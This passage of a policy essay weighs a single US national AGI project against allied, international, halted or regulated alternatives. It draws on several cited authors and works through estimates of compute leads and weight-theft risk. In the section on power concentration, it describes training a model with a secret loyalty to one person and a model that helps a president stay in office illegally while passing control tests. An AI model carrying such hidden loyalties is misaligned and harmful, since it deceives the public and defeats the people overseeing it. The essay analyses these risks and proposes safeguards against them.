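The argument about safety depends more directly on having one project. Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, wants the leader to be able to use some of its lead for safety work. One project could decide on a delay by itself, without five competing companies having to agree to it. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI were improving every week, though he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

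He also argues that the US government, rather than a private company, should command AI that may be more powerful than an army. A chief executive answers to a board, and in his view the special boards of AI companies failed their first test. The government has courts, elections and generals who may refuse illegal orders. He adds that Americans don't rely on privately owned nuclear weapons to keep their government's arsenal in check.

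Most of the energy and security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to thought the government would run a project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore suggest that the Energy Department supervise the project while companies build the models. Investors would earn returns from models that the project could safely sell, and public money would pay for security, control research and oversight. This is probably more realistic than having Congress fund everything, but it would bring some of the commercial pressure into the national project.

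### Whether such a project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take charge of AI development, whether or not people like it. If it will do so anyway, it should start early, while there is time to build secure facilities and train officials. This argument is much weaker if a merger is avoidable.

Aschenbrenner expected a project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By early December 2026 there was none, and President Trump had rejected nationalising the frontier developers. Aschenbrenner thought events such as an AI autonomously hacking critical systems might change minds in Washington. The attack on Hugging Face in July was fairly close to that, yet the government followed it with a voluntary accord and did not merge any developers. His timetable has two years left, but an alarming incident evidently doesn't always lead directly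 to a single project.

Governments also have other precedents. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, and no government has had to confine all work on them to a secret laboratory. The state usually buys from an open industry and guards the last few steps, such as designing a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls so much of the work that leads to them.

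Whether AI is more like electricity or a bomb depends on how much has to be added to a model before it is useful as a weapon. If the model needs secret data and special military equipment, the government can guard those and leave the model in private hands. If a stolen model can plan and carry out an attack by itself, the weights need much stronger protection. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview suggests that AI is already moving towards the second case in cyberattacks.

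Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives the most thorough reply to the claim that centralisation is inevitable. They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. They argue that if revenue is more than twice the cost of training AGI, a second project can enter, share the revenue and still cover its costs.

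This is a little too optimistic, because competition also lowers prices. In the earlier simple market model, each of two firms earns a quarter of customers' total spending after running costs, so spending must be at least four times the cost of entry, not just twice. AI revenue might well reach that level.

Hadshar and Davidson also think governments could stop a leading company from gaining a decisive advantage without taking it over. A government could require the company to sell cheap access to models nearly as capable as its best. It could even make the company sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Selling weights would help competitors keep up, but it would create more copies for spies to steal.

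### The Apollo model

Chessen and Martell accept that the government might launch a very large AGI programme, but want it to resemble the Apollo moon landings. They think secrecy would destroy public trust, and they blame fear of the bomb for much of the later hostility to nuclear power. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest to build power stations and data centres, because China excels at such construction. By their account, China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power capacity five times as fast as the United States.

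Their programme would therefore spend money on far more than one powerful model:

- Advisers would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers.
- Researchers would get funding for methods that companies neglect, in case the current approach stalls.
- A national store of data would record how experts solve practical problems.
- Public projects would apply AI to education, health care and cyber defence.

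An Apollo programme would also fund new energy supplies and safety research. Most of this could happen with five competing developers, so the programme needn't be a single project.

The comparison has limits, because Apollo too was a race against a rival, and NASA directed it towards one goal. Openness is also harder when the main product is a file that a thief can copy. Chessen and Martell themselves want the most expensive models protected as national assets. They disagree with Aschenbrenner more about what the country should do with AI once it has the technology than about security.

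### What a merger would do to the race

A merger would remove the competition between American companies, although Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams inside one project may still compete. Competition is also sometimes useful, as when companies expose faults in each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible. If regulation can prevent the worst shortcuts, there is less to gain from merging.

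The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. As in Armstrong's model, a larger lead would leave more room for caution, so speeding up now could mean less racing later. A simple calculation shows how large the gain might be. Suppose the largest American firm holds a quarter of the country's frontier compute. This share is assumed, though it is close to OpenAI's 28 per cent of the compute held by five leading US developers at the end of 2025. A merger would then give the project four times as much compute as that firm had. If a developer's compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the merger saves

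12 × ln(4)/ln(5) ≈ 10 months.

It would save a year at fourfold growth, which was OpenAI's rate in 2025. Either way, the gain comes only once. A reorganisation that delayed the work by ten months would cancel it out, and so might the bureaucracy that Hadshar and Davidson expect.

China could also merge its own developers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest American developer starts with eight times the compute of the largest Chinese one:

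| What happens | American lead in compute | The same lead in time, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 8 times | 15 months |
| Only the United States merges | 32 times | 26 months |
| Both merge, and China's largest firm had a quarter of its national compute | 8 times | 15 months |
| Both merge, and China's largest firm had a tenth | 3.2 times | 9 months |

If China also merges its projects, the American gain disappears completely when the largest firm in each country had the same share of its country's compute before the mergers. If Chinese compute was more scattered, the American lead shrinks, because China gains more from combining it. The table covers only compute, and a lead in compute isn't necessarily a lead in capability. But it shows that the case for merging to beat China depends on China not merging, or merging badly.

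Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would speed up in response to an American project, and worry that a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult to stop, even with a comfortable lead. Harris and Harris think China is already trying so hard that an American project might change little. Their evidence includes a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure and reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. This shows that Beijing values AI highly, but it is weak evidence that China couldn't try harder.

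### Whether one project is harder to rob

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on the best government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and foreign agencies would probably attack it earlier and harder.

Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its best model's weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project would be safer by this measure unless the extra attacks it attracted pushed its risk above 41 per cent. But a thief would get the best American model from the single project, and might get only the third-best from one of the five companies.

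Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to be better at keeping model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. They see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they aren't security experts.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked thought, as Katzke and Futerman do, that the project's energy use would reveal it. Their intelligence sources said that spreading the computers among several states would not solve the problem, because spies could attack the links between the sites. China might respond by quietly delaying deliveries of transformers and generators. Harris and Harris want the United States to slow China's AI programme too, by methods largely redacted from the published version, and they admit that this could lead to escalation.

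### How one project could help someone seize power

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose merging AI projects into one, mainly because it could concentrate power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could replace some of these people, and whoever ran the only advanced project could deny everyone else the same AI.

A developer that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to competitors. A single project doesn't face this pressure to share, so its leaders might have a much stronger model than anyone outside, including the people who are supposed to supervise them.

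They might also give the model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person while it appears to serve the public. If government departments and the armed forces then adopted the model, the loyalty would spread with it. If there were several independent laboratories, they would have the skills to notice something wrong and a reason to expose it. With one project, most of the people with those skills would work for it. The project and the government would also become so closely linked that neither could easily restrain the other.

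Aschenbrenner answers that the armed forces could already seize power, and that American institutions have long prevented it. But those institutions rely on people who can refuse an order. He writes that the head of a private AI company wouldn't need employees' cooperation to stage a coup, since AI would by then do most of their work. By the same reasoning, a president who controlled that AI wouldn't need other people's cooperation either.

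Private development has the same danger if one company gets far ahead. Harris and Harris see concentrated power as a problem in both companies and governments, and they worry that an ordinary political appointee could become more powerful than any leader in history. Several developers of similar strength therefore offer the most protection, which would be lost if they merged or if one got far ahead of the rest.

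Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on how they weigh different dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship if one project had a better chance of keeping AI under control. Hadshar and Davidson say they could easily be wrong about the merger, and that a well-designed project might be better than badly regulated companies.

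### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a project under direct US government control:

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report to the leadership at fixed times, after large increases in compute, and whenever a listed capability appears |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but a longer pause needs senior approval |
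| Board | Civilian experts approve or forbid larger training runs and new uses of a model inside the project |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety methods, while another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists plan for stolen weights, foreign threats and internal power grabs |
| Verification | A separate team develops ways to check an international agreement |
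| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in AI research |

Many of these safeguards have precedents. She cites CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. The rule that junior staff can stop a training run resembles Toyota's practice of letting any worker halt a production line by pulling a cord. A foreign agent could misuse this power, so she would require a senior colleague's approval for any pause longer than about an hour.

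The board would hold its most important votes at fixed points, such as before training starts and before the project uses a new model for its own research. At each point the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. She bases the board partly on a nuclear safety board with up to five members, no more than three from one party. If the AI board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, four would have to agree, so one party's members couldn't approve a dangerous step alone.

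This would be a much stronger check than most developers have now, provided Congress gave the board legal power and the president respected it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to prove that far more advanced models are safe, so she thinks pauses would probably be needed. A government that had founded the project to beat China would find pauses hard to accept.

The safeguards deal less well with misuse by the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most of that problem outside her study, and limits the board to technical safety partly so that it doesn't become too powerful. But a model that faithfully helped a president stay in office illegally could pass a test for loss of control. Harris and Harris suggest more direct protections. Several people would have to approve major decisions, overseers would talk to researchers without going through their managers, and nobody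 could use a highly persuasive model alone.

Secrecy makes all of this harder, because a very small group of overseers is less likely to leak but easier to corrupt. During the Manhattan Project, even the vice president didn't know about the bomb. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which is a useful minimum.

### A partnership among allies

Other countries would have good reasons to fear an American project, even if it never threatened Americans. Belfield therefore prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks it against private and purely national projects on seven criteria, and it comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse. He ranks a national project higher on security, and both alternatives higher on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the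 feasibility ranking is particularly important because the partnership's advantages depend on its being formed.

Allies would share the cost and contribute things the United States needs. Taiwan's chip production depends on machines from the Netherlands and on companies in Japan and South Korea. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and already share intelligence with the United States.

Belfield expects the United States to notify and consult its allies but decide for itself, without giving them a vote. Their influence would come from the threat to leave and take their money, chips or equipment with them. This threat could be serious while the project was buying hardware, but much weaker after it had built its data centres and trained AGI. East Asian allies also depend on American forces for their defence, so they would hesitate to leave at any stage.

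He hopes the arrangement would reassure China, because an American president could hardly plan a surprise attack without any ally noticing. It would reassure China much less if the allies could not stop such an attack. Taiwan's participation could also look like a provocation, but leaving Taiwan out would be awkward because the project needs its chips.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies formal votes, but only on the most important decisions. It models the project on the satellite organisation Intelsat, because AGI would probably have mostly commercial uses. The United States could settle everyday matters alone, which should make the project faster to run and easier for the US government to accept.

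The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could join later as investors. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

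Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% | Not clear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model or changing the principles it follows, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent, so they could outvote everyone else if they all agreed.

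Companies' shares complicate this because they carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent set aside for later investors, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 78, exactly two thirds, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary avoids this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits that condition. A government that joined to restrain the United States should insist on including it.

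The plan also has physical protections in case the United States tries to take over. Every founder would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that unlocking them would require at least six founders. This works well for weights in storage, but once the founders have unlocked a model for use, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it, and half of the compute would be in the United States. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches, and suggests that each country could instead be able to destroy only its own chips.

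Forethought's draft treaty contains no rule about leaving. Members would replace this interim agreement within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A member could still withdraw in practice, but it would lose access to AI-related trade if it resumed frontier training without permission. Leaving would therefore be expensive for a small country, but less so for the United States, which would hold most of the shares and half of the hardware.

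China could join as an investor but not as a founder. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. If China stayed outside but stopped frontier training, it would get access to some models, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the 10 per cent. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among qualifying countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 of the 10 percentage points.

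China would therefore have to give up its own frontier projects in return for a promise from an organisation that its main rival dominated, which is close to the bargain the Soviet Union rejected in the Baruch Plan. The trade benefits are real and might appeal to countries with no hope of building AGI, but they seem much less likely to satisfy China, unless it thought it was losing the race anyway.

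Forethought tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but the plan's author has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. Either outcome would weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

### A global project or a halt

A project under the United Nations would have a better claim to speak for humanity, and it could include China from the beginning. But a disagreement in the Security Council could stop it, and Forethought thinks it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments. Some people prefer one worldwide research laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. The laboratory would end the race only if every country able to train frontier models stopped training them outside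 it.

Other writers don't want anyone to build AGI yet. *The Hopium Wars* argues that a coalition of democracies can't safely win a race against China, because neither side would be able to control the AGI it built. This argument is less persuasive if the leading country could work out how to control AGI in time.

Keep the Future Human describes how a lasting limit might work. Countries would agree on a maximum amount of compute for training and running AI, and chips would report their use to an international agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers found very strong guarantees of safety. Work could continue on AI that lacks the dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and high capability. For example, a system that only designs proteins could be extremely useful without being able to run a company.

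Such a halt needs more participants than any other plan, since one country outside it with enough chips could ruin it. It is also easy to leave, because a government that kept its data centres and researchers could resume development within weeks. The other participants would need to detect this quickly. China might join a halt more readily than an American-led project, because it would not have to accept American control of AGI. But Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, given their doubts about earlier arms agreements. Those interviews predate the dialogue that the United States and China opened in the autumn of 2026, which is still far from producing a treaty.

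Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a smaller first step, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI reached an agreed level and invite other countries to draft treaties. At fivefold growth a year, one month adds about 14 per cent to a developer's compute, a gain that a country with a large lead can easily give up. But the pause would start when AI had begun to improve itself very quickly, and a month could then be worth far more. A month is also very little time to negotiate a treaty.

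### Regulated private competition

The alternative to all these plans is to keep several companies but regulate them much more strictly. Belfield describes how this might develop in stages. Companies would assess the risks before a large training run, improve their security, let auditors inspect their data centres and eventually wait for permission to release a dangerous model. A government could deny the newest chips to any company that refused. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body might also have to approve the training of significantly more capable models. Decisions would then be centralised, but several companies would still hold the compute and the capability.

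Every company that wanted advanced chips would have to take part. A company could leave by giving up frontier work or by moving abroad, where export controls might still stop it from buying the chips. Regulated competition is also the most feasible option, because the companies already exist and governments have begun to review their models.

Regulating several American companies instead of merging them might make an immediate crisis less likely, because China would have no sudden merger to respond to. But if one of the companies came close to superintelligence, Beijing could fear it as much as a government project. American regulation alone would also not limit Chinese development, so companies would keep arguing that strict rules help China. A regulator could at least test that argument against evidence from several companies, whereas the leaders of a national project would be judging their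 own pace.

Governments can merge companies later if regulation fails, but breaking up a project that controlled the most powerful AI would be much harder. Aschenbrenner would answer that the model weights could be in China by then. Some of the slow work can start without a merger. Harris and Harris recommend securing the existing laboratories whether or not there is a national project, and the government could also build a highly secure data centre and let several companies use it.
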